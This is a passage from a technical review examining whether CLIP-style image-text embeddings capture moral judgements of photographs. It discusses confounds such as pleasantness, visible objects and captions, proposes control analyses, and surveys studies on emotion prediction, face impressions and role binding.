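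The predictions come from the sum of the image vector and the caption vector. The image vector reflects only what the photograph shows, but a caption can mention a gas attack that is nowhere in the frame. The probe also learned from one-line machine descriptions of SMID pictures, then processed captions by journalists, who name places, events and culprits. Rerunning the analysis with the image vectors alone would show how much the captions affect the predictions.

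If the explanation is right, the scores could still measure at least three different things. Four imaginary news photographs separate them:

| Photograph | Wrongdoing | Suffering | Unpleasant to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat children after a gas attack | Yes, before the picture | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors treat children after an earthquake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubbish floats in a flooded cellar | No | No | Yes |
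| A smiling manager signs a false invoice | Yes | No | No |

A score that tracks wrongdoing should be low for the gas attack and the invoice. One that tracks suffering should be low for both groups of children, and one that tracks unpleasantness should be low for everything except the invoice. The doctors complicate the table because they are doing something good in both hospital pictures, so a rater who focuses on them may score either picture as praiseworthy.

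The results by newspaper section fit all three readings. Health pictures had the highest average moral valence, 3.28 on the five-point scale, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the many pictures of people and animals receiving treatment. Sports, business, science and technology all averaged between 3.09 and 3.12. Many business stories are about fraud, but a photograph of a fraudster usually shows only a person in a suit. A picture of treatment in a clean clinic shows kindness, but it is also more pleasant to look at than a picture of treatment in a bombed street.

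Other classifiers trained on SMID respond to suffering and danger even when no one has done wrong. Schramowski and Kersting's classifier flagged ImageNet images of burning churches, air disasters, mountain-bike accidents and injured penguins. If Zhu and colleagues' probe behaves similarly, a region with many earthquakes would score as less moral than one with few.

The large number of pictures doesn't solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues used bootstrap tests to check that the differences between newspaper sections were not due to chance. Averaging over thousands of photographs removes errors that vary randomly between pictures, but not errors that a whole group of pictures shares.

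The word "bias" also doesn't specify where the difference arises. There may have been more war in one region, the newspaper may have chosen war pictures over others, or the probe may score similar scenes differently depending on where they take place. To test the last possibility, a researcher could compare only similar scenes, such as weddings, classrooms and football matches, across all regions. If classrooms in Nairobi still scored below classrooms in New York, the probe would be responding to something other than war, perhaps poor buildings or the people themselves. Schramowski and colleagues caution that a classifier tuned on SMID mainly reflects the norms of the people who chose and rated its pictures, along with whatever CLIP learned from the web.

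### Baselines from objects and pleasantness

The first control is to predict the moral ratings without the embedding. For objects, a researcher lists what is in each picture and fits a regression that predicts the ratings from the list. Zhu and colleagues tested a rough version of this using word counts from machine captions, which explained more than half as much of the variance in moral valence as CLIP's image vectors did. Objects probably contribute more than that, since a one-line caption leaves most of them out. Annotators or a modern detector could list the people, weapons, animals, injuries and places in each picture much more completely.

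Crone and colleagues' pleasantness ratings explain 76% of the variance in average moral valence, compared with 67% for the CLIP probe. A probe that detected only pleasantness could therefore do about as well as the CLIP probe. Suppose it explained 87% of the variance in pleasantness, which is what OpenAI's best CLIP model averaged on ratings of feelings, and its errors were unrelated to morality. It would then explain 0.87 × 0.76, or about 66%, of the variance in moral valence. CLIP's score on SMID is therefore not evidence that its vectors contain any moral information beyond pleasantness.

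SMID may make morality and pleasantness look more alike than they are in general, because its contributors searched for moral concepts such as cruelty and teamwork. *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation* (2024) collected ratings of described episodes, including some that were emotional but morally neutral. Morality correlated strongly with pleasantness across the moral and immoral episodes, but among the neutral ones, pleasantness varied widely while morality hardly changed. Photographs of storms, wounds from a fall, spiders and birthday cakes would probably show the same pattern, and a probe that relies on pleasantness would get them wrong.

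### Predicting what the baselines leave over

The next control is to remove whatever the baselines can explain and test whether the embedding predicts the rest. If $p_i$ is the average pleasantness of picture $i$ and $o_i$ its list of objects, the researcher fits

$$m_i=a+b\,p_i+c\cdot o_i+r_i$$

on the training pictures and keeps the remainders $r_i$. A probe then learns to predict the remainders from the embeddings. For the test pictures, the researcher computes the remainders with the same $a$, $b$ and $c$ and checks the probe's predictions against them.

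With pleasantness alone, and an invented line of $m=0.9+0.7p$, four pictures might come out like this:

| Photograph | Pleasantness | Moral valence | Predicted from pleasantness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man kicks a dog | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.95 | −0.45 |
| Mourners at a funeral | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.02 | +1.08 |
| Guests take cocaine at a cheerful party | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.28 | −1.08 |
| A nurse bandages a child's knee | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.42 | +0.98 |

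The remainder is negative for pictures that people judge more harshly than their unpleasantness would predict, and positive for those they judge more kindly. The picture of the kicked dog has a small remainder, even though the act is plainly immoral, because the picture is also very unpleasant. The funeral and the party are the most important examples. A probe that responds only to pleasantness cannot predict the last column, so a probe that does predict it must use something else in the vectors.

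In SMID, about 24% of the variance in moral valence would remain after removing pleasantness. If the average ratings have a reliability between 0.96 and 0.98 and their errors are independent, between 14% and 29% of that remainder is noise, so a perfect probe would explain between 71% and 86% of it. Every picture in the collection should be tested in turn, as in tenfold cross-validation, because the uncertainty from a single test set of 590 pictures could hide a small effect.

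The control can also remove too much. People may find a beating unpleasant partly because it is wrong, so subtracting pleasantness may also remove some of the moral judgement. The same applies to objects, since a guillotine is a large part of why the picture is disturbing. Success on the remainders would be good evidence that a space carries moral information apart from pleasantness and objects. Failure would be harder to interpret, because statistics alone cannot assign the overlap to either side.

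Besides pleasantness and objects, other candidates include excitement and visible suffering. SMID includes ratings of how exciting each picture is, which could go into the same equation. It has no separate ratings of visible suffering, so researchers would have to collect them before they could separate the gas attack from the earthquake.

### Unseen kinds of scene

A probe can also do well by learning an average rating for each kind of scene, such as low for battlefields and high for hospitals. Splitting the pictures randomly into training and test sets doesn't reveal this, because both sets contain battlefields and hospitals. To check for it, a researcher could sort SMID into about twenty topics, train the probe on all but one, and test how well it ranks the pictures in the topic left out.

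Conwell and colleagues tested whether probes for beauty transfer between kinds of pictures, using networks trained on ImageNet. Probes trained and tested on faces correlated with people's ratings at 0.88 on average, the highest for any kind of picture. When the face probes had to predict ratings for the OASIS photographs, the average fell almost to zero (0.055). Probes trained on landscapes did better, averaging 0.31 across the OASIS categories. When probes were trained on landscapes from one collection and tested on landscapes from the other, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.47.

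Those face probes had learned what makes a face attractive, which is little help in predicting whether a photograph of a dog or a street is beautiful. A moral probe could fail in the same way. It might learn from pictures of people that raised fists are bad, which wouldn't help it rate a picture of a polluted river. Until someone trains a probe without some of SMID's topics and tests it on those topics, we won't know whether CLIP's vectors have one direction for moral valence or many narrower ones that a probe adds up.

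Using new collections of pictures makes the test even harder. Jeong and colleagues used one frozen classifier on four sets of pictures, including one about sexual intent and one about violence. However, their classifier was trained on sentences and did poorly on SMID. A probe trained on SMID's photographs could be tested the same way. Each set should include harmless pictures of the same places and people, or the probe could succeed by recognising which collection a picture came from.

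### Pairs that differ in one fact

The strictest control keeps everything in the picture the same except what makes it right or wrong. Suppose two photographs show the same nurse and child in the same clinic, but the nurse bandages the child in one and slaps the child in the other. A list of objects barely helps to tell which photograph shows the wrong act. Pairs that differ only in who acts on whom are harder still, because even the action is the same.

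Such pairs do not automatically control for pleasantness, since the slap is also the more unpleasant picture. Some pairs should therefore contain two equally unpleasant pictures. One might show a man lying bleeding beside a fallen ladder, and the other might show him lying bleeding beside another man with a bat. People could rate both pictures to confirm that they are equally unpleasant. If a probe consistently scored the second picture as worse across many such pairs, including some with objects other than bats, it would be responding to something closer to wrongdoing than to blood.

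## Evidence from emotion, social traits and other abstract properties

Researchers have tested image-text models for many properties that, like wrongdoing, a photograph does not record directly, such as sadness, honesty and a bird's home continent. Their results help to show whether morality is a special case. Beauty ratings and moral ratings are both fairly easy to predict from CLIP's image vectors, and visible content may explain much of why both predictions succeed.

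### Mood and feel

*Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (Wang, Chan and Loy, 2022) presents CLIP-IQA, an image quality assessment method that scores photographs with pairs of opposite prompts, such as "Happy photo." and "Sad photo." A single prompt can be ambiguous, since "a rich image" might have a lot of detail or show a lot of money. Using two opposites reduces the task to finding which prompt the photograph is closer to.

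The study used five pairs of words: happy and sad, scary and peaceful, complex and simple, natural and synthetic, new and old. For each attribute, 25 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs and chose, for example, the happier one. CLIP's choices matched theirs about 80% of the time on all five attributes, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 15 pairs, the standard error for each attribute is about 10 percentage points. If the pairs came from the two ends of CLIP's ranking, as the published examples did, the test was easier than one with random pairs. The simplest rival explanation is that CLIP could be detecting visible content, such as smiles and sunshine in the happier photographs and black-and-white film in the older ones.

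Wang and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the prompts matters, using photographs that people had rated for technical quality. Scores from the prompts "Good photo." and "Bad photo." had a rank correlation of 0.695 with the ratings. With the same adjectives in the frame "A photo of ...", the correlation was only 0.116. When the researchers kept the encoders frozen and learned the two prompt vectors from rated photographs, it rose to 0.895. The image vectors therefore contained much more information about quality than the researchers could recover with any of the written prompts.

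### Emotions in abstract art

Abstract paintings are a harder test because they contain no smiles. Widhoelzl and Takmaz (2024), in *Decoding Emotions in Abstract Art*, used 901 pictures from a collection that excludes recognisable objects. Annotators had chosen, from four pictures at a time, the one that most evoked a given emotion. Widhoelzl and Takmaz labelled each picture with the emotion for which annotators had chosen it most often.

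| Method | Correct emotion out of five |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 20% |
| Always answering "disgust", the commonest label | 35.4% |
| Emotion words alone as prompts, smaller CLIP | 11.4% |
| Best prompts, larger CLIP | 29.1% |
| Ten nearest labelled pictures, smaller CLIP | 47.5% |

The best prompts used phrases suited to art, such as "a sense of fiery intensity" for anger. They were more accurate than random guessing but less accurate than always answering "disgust".

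The last method predicts a picture's emotion from the ten labelled pictures with the most similar CLIP vectors. With about 180 test pictures, the standard error is just under 4 points, so the method's lead over always guessing the most common label is unlikely to be luck. This suggests that CLIP's vectors for these paintings are organised partly by emotion, although the prompts mostly fail to capture this.

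Colour may explain much of this. The happy pictures were often orange, white or yellow, while black was common in those that evoked fear. Nearest neighbours could share an emotion simply because they have similar colours. Running the same nearest-neighbour method on colours alone would show how much CLIP adds.

### Predicting what viewers feel

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models that answer questions in words. The models had to name the emotion that people had rated highest for a picture and to predict the ratings. The results indicate how much of a viewer's reaction a current model can infer from a picture, but they don't measure what a CLIP vector contains.

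On a set of 504 photographs, the best model at naming emotions was Gemini 3 Flash. Its F1 score, weighted by how common each emotion was, reached 84.2%. Always answering "happiness" would score about 37%, because happiness was the top emotion for 268 of the pictures. The average hides large differences:

| Emotion | Pictures where it was rated highest | F1 for naming it | Correlation with human ratings |
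|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 268 | 93.6% | 0.93 |
| Sadness | 102 | 82.3% | 0.94 |
| Disgust | 85 | 83.3% | 0.92 |
| Fear | 23 | 73.7% | 0.90 |
| Surprise | 19 | 9.5% | 0.82 |
| Anger | 7 | 0% | 0.84 |

A model that detected only how unpleasant a picture is could not separate disgust, fear and sadness this well. But recognising objects might be enough if insects usually disgust people and graves usually sadden them.

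Nowicki and colleagues suggest that anger and surprise are harder to predict because they depend on context. Anger often involves a judgement about what someone did, and surprise depends on what the viewer expected. The last column complicates this explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash predicted the amount of anger fairly well but never correctly named it as the strongest emotion. Anger was strongest in only seven pictures, so the 0% score is weak evidence. The evidence that surprise is harder is stronger. On a second set of 692 photographs, the model's correlation with surprise ratings was only 0.59, although the estimated agreement between two halves of the human raters was 0.92.

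The researchers also gave two models information about individual raters, but including age, gender and country generally made the predictions worse. Describing a rater in a prompt is therefore not yet a good substitute for collecting separate labels from different groups.

### Warmth and competence in faces

People quickly form impressions of strangers from their faces, and these impressions are often wrong. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP's space contains similar impressions. They used 18,000 computer-generated images in which race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose varied independently. They scored each image by its cosine similarity to a sentence such as "a photo of a friendly person", minus its cosine similarity to "a photo of a person". The subtraction matters because even the neutral sentence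 matched some groups better than others.

Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The simplest explanation for the effect of smiling is that captions tend to call smiling people friendly, but this doesn't explain why the same change of expression affected groups differently. Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling most broadly. Small differences in brightness between the groups might contribute to this. Hausladen and colleagues also tested only one version of CLIP, and the patterns were much less clear in two collections of real photographs, where expression and lighting vary freely.

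The scores have no accuracy or chance level because the faces don't belong to real people, so there is no true warmth or competence to compare them with. The scores can only reflect associations that CLIP learned from pictures and captions.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a larger study by Wolfe and colleagues, who compared 43 CLIP models with human first impressions of faces. The more people agreed on an impression, the more strongly the models reproduced it, even for traits a face cannot show, such as trustworthiness. A likely reason is that a widely shared stereotype influences many captions in the same direction, while individual opinions tend to cancel out. Predicting these impressions well is therefore evidence that a model has learned what people think of a face, not what the person is like. The same limit applies to a probe trained on moral ratings.

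### How invisible facts in a description can help

Descriptions of things a picture doesn't show can also improve classification. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to describe classes of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars, rewarding it more when a description had a higher cosine similarity with pictures of its class. They did this with seven image-text models on six datasets, for a total of 42 experiments.

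In 33 of the experiments, the new descriptions classified pictures more accurately than 80 generic prompts did. In 19 of those 33, the informative descriptions were enough on their own to improve accuracy. Facts about things other than appearance, such as habitat, contributed substantially in 15 of the 19. Because the 19 were a selected group, those 15 make up only 36% of all the experiments.

The rival explanation is that any extra text may help. Some of the descriptions contained no information about the class at all, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by its name. The four cases below separate the kinds of description:

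| Model and pictures | Generic prompts | No useful information | Visible facts | Invisible facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, flowers | 63.3% | 72.2% | 66.9% | 73.5% |
| ALIGN, flowers | 59.4% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| CLIP, dogs | 59.6% | 60.7% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| ALIGN, dogs | 52.4% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

For CLIP on flowers, invisible facts added 10.2 percentage points, but text with no useful information added 8.9. The ALIGN result on flowers is better evidence that the facts themselves help, because invisible facts added 2.9 points and uninformative text made no difference. ChatGPT sorted the descriptions into these categories and agreed with the researchers' judgement 86% to 88% of the time, so some descriptions are in the wrong category.

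These gains can occur even if the image vector doesn't encode the invisible fact, because changing the description changes only the text vector. Suppose a photograph of a bobolink, a North American bird, has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a bobolink" and 0.28 with "a photo of a starling", so the classifier chooses the starling. If captions about North American birds often accompany pictures of open grassland, adding "a North American bird" moves the bobolink's text vector towards the vectors of such pictures. The cosine might rise to 0.29, and the classifier would then choose correctly. The image vector encodes the grass and feathers but not the continent, and the same words might make the classification worse if the bobolink were in a European zoo.

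A description can also clarify an unusual name. A lenten rose is a hellebore, not a rose, and including that in the description may move the text vector away from roses. The wording may also resemble the captions a model learned from. Adding "Click to enlarge." to an ordinary prompt raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.2% to 78.2% but slightly lowered CLIP's. A longer prompt that finds more pictures of betrayal could work in any of these ways, even if the image vectors contain nothing about broken promises.

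### What the text encoder represents

How well a text prompt works also depends on how well the text encoder represents abstract words. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) compared CLIP's text encoder with language models trained only on text. One task was to predict how concrete people had rated 14,562 nouns. Concreteness is high for words like "bench" and low for words like "story". The researchers put each noun into a sentence such as "I see the ..." and measured how similar the sentence's vector was to the vector for the same sentence with a placeholder instead of the noun.

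| Task | Chance | CLIP | Sentence-BERT (text only) | BERT-base (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness of a noun (correlation) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Typical colour of an object, nine choices | 11% | 84% | 20% | 35% |
| Missing verb in a sentence, ten choices | 10% | 13% | 24% | 90% |
| Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 50% | 56% | 55% | 62% |

CLIP did best on the two visual tasks but worse than BERT on the other two, verbs and reviews. However, BERT answered the last three tasks by filling in a blank, as it was trained to do, while CLIP and Sentence-BERT relied on cosine similarities for all four. Sentence-BERT also did poorly on verbs and reviews, so the method may account for much of CLIP's weakness there. Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison on moral sentences by training classifiers on both kinds of encoder, and CLIP still did worse than a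 text-only model.

CLIP's text encoder is much better at representing the pleasantness of single words. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, found a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings in its best layer, compared with 0.76 for GPT-2, a text-only model of similar design. This is compatible with the poor result on reviews. "This cake is delicious" and "this cake tastes bad" could accompany the same photograph, so training the encoder to match pictures with captions does little to separate them. Because the encoder does capture the pleasantness of single words, a moral prompt such as "cruel" may retrieve pictures that are unpleasant but not cruel.

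Wolfe and Caliskan also cite a 2021 study by Goh and colleagues, who found individual units in such image encoders that respond to a concept in photographs, symbols and written words. A unit like this could help a text prompt find an abstract theme that has familiar symbols. But the unit might be responding to learned symbols or to the letters themselves, so its response would not show that the encoder recognises the theme in an unfamiliar scene.

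Many abstract words lack a typical image. Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024), in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, collected pictures for about 500 abstract and 500 concrete nouns and measured how much the pictures of each noun varied. Simple features such as colour and texture separated the two groups better than features from an object-recognition network did. Tater and colleagues did not test CLIP, but their examples show the problem with using prompts for abstract words. Pictures of "accountability" can look very different, and even when pictures look alike, as those of "allegiance" can, they may not make the idea clear.

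### Figures made of seven pieces

Tangrams are black silhouettes made from the same seven geometric pieces. Matching them to descriptions tests whether a model can connect loose language to an unfamiliar shape. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, used descriptions that players gave in a guessing game, such as "lady facing right diamond head". The model had to choose the right figure out of twelve, so chance accuracy was 8.3%.

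The small CLIP model chose correctly in 17.8% of 991 trials. A larger CLIP reached 26.2% and the large SigLIP 39.5%, while people reached 77% to 80%. SigLIP is also trained contrastively, so the low CLIP score does not reflect a general limit of contrastive training. SigLIP differs from CLIP in its loss, its training data and its finer division of the image into patches, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

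The simplest explanation for the poor scores is that silhouettes look very different from the photographs that make up most of these models' training data. Stating in CLIP's text input that the pictures were tangrams lowered its accuracy by 5 to 6 points. On a second set of 1,013 figures, CLIP tended to do worse on shapes that people describe in many different ways, though the correlation was weak (−0.14 for the small model and −0.26 for the larger one).

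Bingham matched SigLIP's accuracy without using a learned vision model to compare shapes. A commercial search engine found photographs for each description, and a classical program compared the photographs' outlines with the tangrams. The program had extra pictures and relied on the search engine to connect words with images.

### Training on species names brings out habitats

Training on one kind of label can make another property easier to predict. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP model on 214 million pictures of living things. The text for each picture gave names for the organism, such as its species, genus and family, but did not describe its habitat. The researchers then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on its vectors.

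| Model | Habitats of fish | Traits of animals | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before training on species | 27.9% | 61.6% | 42.7% |
| DINOv2, trained without text | 37.4% | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 39.8% | 69.5% | 57.5% |

Gu and colleagues call these abilities emergent. They argue that related species tend to live in similar places and have similar bodies, so pulling relatives together also groups animals by habitat. The same tendency provides the simplest rival explanation, because a classifier that recognises a fish's family can often guess where it lives without any other information about habitat. A stricter test would use closely related fish, some from rivers and some from the sea. The model also scores only 2.4 points higher than DINOv2 on habitat, and the species labels may not account for all of that gap because the two models differ in other ways.

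The species labels did not erase differences within a species. As the training set grew, young animals became easier to distinguish from adults, and males from females. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that label training removes most of the variance within a class, but both can be true. Gu and colleagues divide the squared distance between two group averages by the spread within the groups:

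$$\text{separation}=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average vectors of two groups, such as young and adult birds, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure the spread within each group. If training halves the distance between the averages but cuts each spread to a quarter, the numerator falls to 1/4 and the denominator to 1/16. The separation is then four times as large, even though the averages are closer together.

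Gu and colleagues also explain why such differences needn't increase the loss. The loss depends on the dot products between a picture's vector and the species' text vectors. Moving the picture's vector at right angles to those text vectors leaves the dot products unchanged, so differences in age and sex can lie along those directions. No direction can be at right angles to all the text vectors, because there are 952,000 groups of organisms and far fewer dimensions. But the names of species that the model might confuse matter most, which may leave enough directions for age and sex.

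Moral labels could have similar side effects. If pictures labelled "care" often show hospitals, training on that label could make hospitals easier to detect. Training on emotions could likewise improve moral predictions because emotion ratings and moral ratings overlap.

### What predicts success

These results fit a simple pattern. A property is easiest to find if it shows in typical scenes and captions mention it. The entries for captions in this table are estimates, not counts:

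| Shows in typical scenes? | Do captions mention it? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Often | Happiness | Prompts and question-answering models do well |
| Yes | Seldom | Technical quality of a photograph | Written prompts are unreliable, but learned prompts do well |
| No | Often | A flower's native region | Words can help through visible associations |
| No | Seldom | Surprise that depends on expectations | Even strong recent models have difficulty |

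With faces, a model can also succeed by reproducing a stereotype. A person's face does not show whether they are honest, but CLIP can still associate honesty with captions and smiles.

Morality fits this pattern and doesn't need a separate category. In Zhu and colleagues' results for colour photographs, the easiest foundation to predict was authority, which often shows in uniforms and salutes, and the second hardest was fairness. Purity is an exception, since it had the lowest score even though dirt and decay are easy to photograph. This may be because the purity scale also covers drug use and prostitution, which look very different from dirt.

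## When the moral fact is a role or lies outside the picture

Two photographs can show the same people and objects but differ morally. A photograph of a robber tying up a shopkeeper contains the same people, rope and shop as one of a shopkeeper tying up a robber. The picture shows who is tying up whom, but the embedding may lose that information, which a better encoder could preserve. In other cases, no encoder can recover the morally relevant fact because the picture doesn't show it, such as whether a man wheeling a bicycle away is its owner or a thief.

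### How one vector loses track of roles

"A robber ties up a shopkeeper" and "A shopkeeper ties up a robber" contain the same words. If a text encoder only added up one vector per word, both sentences would get the same vector, and so the same cosine with every picture. To separate them, the encoder has to add something that depends on how the words are arranged, such as a component for "the robber does the tying". Attaching the right adjective to the right noun poses the same problem, and researchers call both binding.

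CLIP's text encoder processes word order, but order changes the vector only slightly. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) compared captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" with versions that swap the colours. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the two vectors were 0.24 apart on average, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.97. A picture's cosines with the two captions can differ by at most the distance between the caption vectors.

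Widening that distance does little to lower the training loss. Lo proves this for a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per picture. If a share $\pi$ of the wrong captions rearrange the words of the right one, and the model easily rejects all the others, learning to bind can lower the loss by at most about $0.69\pi$. When one wrong caption in 10,000 is rearranged, that is at most about 0.00007. Adding rearranged captions to the training data raises the share. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned in this way, places the two captions 0.32 apart, although its training differed in other ways too.

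Roles nested inside other roles are harder still. Whether a woman was right to push a man may depend on whether he was hitting a child. Lo analyses encoders that tag each part of a sentence with its role and average the parts, level by level. With two parts per level, swapping two words lowers the cosine between the old and new vectors by 1 at the first level, 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the third. In simulations with 512 dimensions, the difference could be distinguished from noise only down to the second level. Encoders that build their vectors differently could avoid this limit.

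### The argument that no such space can work

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry and that no training could solve it. They imagine perfect encoders that can place every picture and text anywhere on the sphere, and reason as follows:

1. A picture of a car and a ball must be closer to the words "car" and "ball" than to the name of anything absent.
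2. The best vector for that picture is therefore the sum of the car vector and the ball vector, rescaled to length 1. It maximises similarity to the objects present minus similarity to those absent, if the vectors of all objects together roughly cancel out.
3. Recolouring a car must change its vector less than replacing the car with another object. The vector for a red car is therefore the car vector, slightly shrunk, plus a small amount of the vector for "red".
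4. If "red" is equally close to cars and balls, that amount is the same for both.
5. A red car with a black ball then has the same vector as a black car with a red ball.

With $c$, $b$, $r$ and $k$ for car, ball, red and black, the last step is just a change in the order of a sum:

$$\big[(1-\delta)c+pr\big]+\big[(1-\delta)b+qk\big]=\big[(1-\delta)c+qk\big]+\big[(1-\delta)b+pr\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the small amount of shrinking, and $p$ and $q$ are the amounts of red and black. By the same reasoning, the two pictures of the robber and the shopkeeper would merge if "tying" and "tied" behaved like colours. Kang and colleagues conclude that neither retraining CLIP nor re-projecting its vectors can help.

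Step 2 is the weak point. Step 1 requires only that present objects rank above absent ones, and many vectors besides the sum achieve this. Suppose $s$ is the sum, $u$ is a direction at right angles to every object and colour, and the two pictures have the vectors $0.995s+0.1u$ and $0.995s-0.1u$. Every object's cosine shrinks by half a percent, so the ranking stays the same, but the cosine between the two pictures drops from 1 to 0.98. If each caption gets the same addition as its picture, the right caption scores 0.02 higher than the swapped one, which is a clear lead at CLIP's temperature of 0.01.

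Lo proves a general version of this, with the conditions stated slightly differently. In a space of 512 dimensions, present objects can rank above absent ones for scenes of up to 256 objects, while every picture still matches its own caption better than any other. An impossibility proof therefore needs a further premise, for example that a caption's vector depends only on which words occur in it.

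Experiments on CLIP's own vectors also count against the conclusion. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, linear probes on frozen image vectors identified the colour of a given shape in two-object scenes with 96% accuracy. Guessing would score 12%, but a fairer baseline is the 66% that the same probes scored on an encoder trained to detect colours without linking them to shapes. When cosine similarity was used to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was correct only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Multiplying the text vectors by a single trained matrix, which is a re-projection of the kind Kang and colleagues say cannot help, raised this to 95%.

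Their argument applies to vectors that merely add up their parts, and CLIP's comparisons between pictures and captions come close to that. It does not set a limit on joint embedding spaces in general. The probe results come from tidy scenes of coloured shapes. Accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, and a crowded street fight may be harder still.

### Scores on swapped captions

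Most benchmarks for binding give the model a picture, its caption and an altered caption, so random guessing scores 50%. SugarCrepe has one set in which the altered caption swaps two objects and another in which it swaps two attributes. In the relation part of ARO, the altered caption swaps the two sides of a relation, so "the man rides the horse" becomes "the horse rides the man".

Researchers have tried new scoring methods and new training. Kang and colleagues compute the cosine between every word and every patch of the picture, then train a small network to score the resulting grid. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BindCLIP*, also keep CLIP frozen, but match words to patches so that two words compete for the same patch. *CoRe* (2026) reports on newly trained models.

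| Test (guessing scores 50%) | CLIP | Newer results |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, objects exchanged | 60.2% | 63.8% (Kang and colleagues), 70.2% (*CoRe*) |
| SugarCrepe, attributes exchanged | 62.3% | 65.5% (Song and colleagues), 81.2% (*CoRe*) |
| ARO, relation reversed | 53.8% | 57.2% (Song and colleagues), 47.8% (*CoRe*) |

The CLIP scores come from different versions of the model, so differences of a few points mean little. Newer training has raised accuracy on exchanged objects from about 10 points above chance to about 20, out of a possible 50, and has helped more with attributes. Little of this gain is due to CoRe's new method, because a control model trained with only the contrastive loss reached 69.0% and 80.2% on the two SugarCrepe tests. On ARO's relations, which are closest to "who did what to whom", all the models in that comparison scored at chance level.

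The trained matrix reached 82% on ARO's relations, up from 63% for the CLIP version it started from. Part of that gain may come from learning which sentences are plausible, since a model can reject "a horse riding a man" without using the picture. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) introduces a set of 95 pairs that reduces this problem by swapping subject and object only when both are people or animals. Moral tests need pairs of this kind, because a robber can tie up a shopkeeper or the other way around.

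Other recent results are also uneven. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) does better than an earlier fine-tuned model at attaching attributes but worse when objects are exchanged. Embedding models built from generative models look more promising. *ReMatch* (2025) gained 27.3 points on exchanged objects over an earlier model of the same size. But starting from a language model does not guarantee success. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that overall similarity between sentences in four language models followed grammar rather than roles, although some attention heads did capture roles.

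A stricter kind of benchmark uses two pictures and two captions. The model passes only if it matches each picture to its own caption and each caption to its own picture, so both correct pairs must have higher cosines than both wrong pairs. By chance, this happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 16.7% of the time. *CompoSET* (2026) reports that six versions of CLIP scored between 6.8% and 8.8% on Winoground, the best-known test of this type.

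Scores below chance do not mean that CLIP has the roles backwards. Suppose it gives these cosines:

| Picture | "A robber ties up a shopkeeper" | "A shopkeeper ties up a robber" |
|---|---|---|
| The robber ties | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| The shopkeeper ties | 0.29 | 0.285 |

The second picture is closer to the wrong sentence, so the model fails. But the first sentence has higher cosines with both pictures, perhaps because it resembles more captions from the training data. Comparing the sum for the correct pairs (0.595) with the sum for the wrong pairs (0.59) cancels this advantage and leaves a small signal about roles.

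Some of the trouble comes from the text encoder alone. Each SugarCrepe++ item has two correct captions in different words and one wrong caption that reuses the words of a correct one. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) reports that when the wrong caption swaps two objects, CLIP placed the two correct captions closest together only 19.7% of the time, while people recognised them as the matching pair 96.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, so the encoder evidently responds more to shared words than to shared meaning.

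### Facts the picture lacks

No improvement in binding can reveal who owns a bicycle. If several stories fit a picture $x$, the score with the smallest expected squared error is their average,

$$s(x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,m_h$$

where $P(h\mid x)$ is the probability of story $h$ given the picture, and $m_h$ is the moral rating people would give if they knew that story was true. Suppose people rate an owner taking his bicycle 3.1 and a thief taking it 1.4. If 95% of men in such pictures are owners, the best score is 3.0. If the man is holding bolt cutters and the chance of theft rises to 60%, the best score is 2.1. That is too low for an owner who has lost his key and too high for a thief.

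Pictures of knives raise the same problem. An operating theatre in the background usually shows that the person holding the blade is a surgeon and not an attacker, but a close-up of a gloved hand and a blade may not. Testing a probe on SMID cannot reveal this problem, because SMID's raters had to guess the story behind the pictures themselves. A probe that predicted their ratings perfectly would reproduce their guesses, including any prejudice about who looks like a thief.

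A caption can specify who owns something, whether someone consented, what a person intended or what happened a minute earlier. Language models represent moral differences between sentences. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes that separated moral dilemmas from neutral sentences of similar length with 94.2% accuracy. CLIP's text encoder is weaker, as its results on the ETHICS sentences showed.

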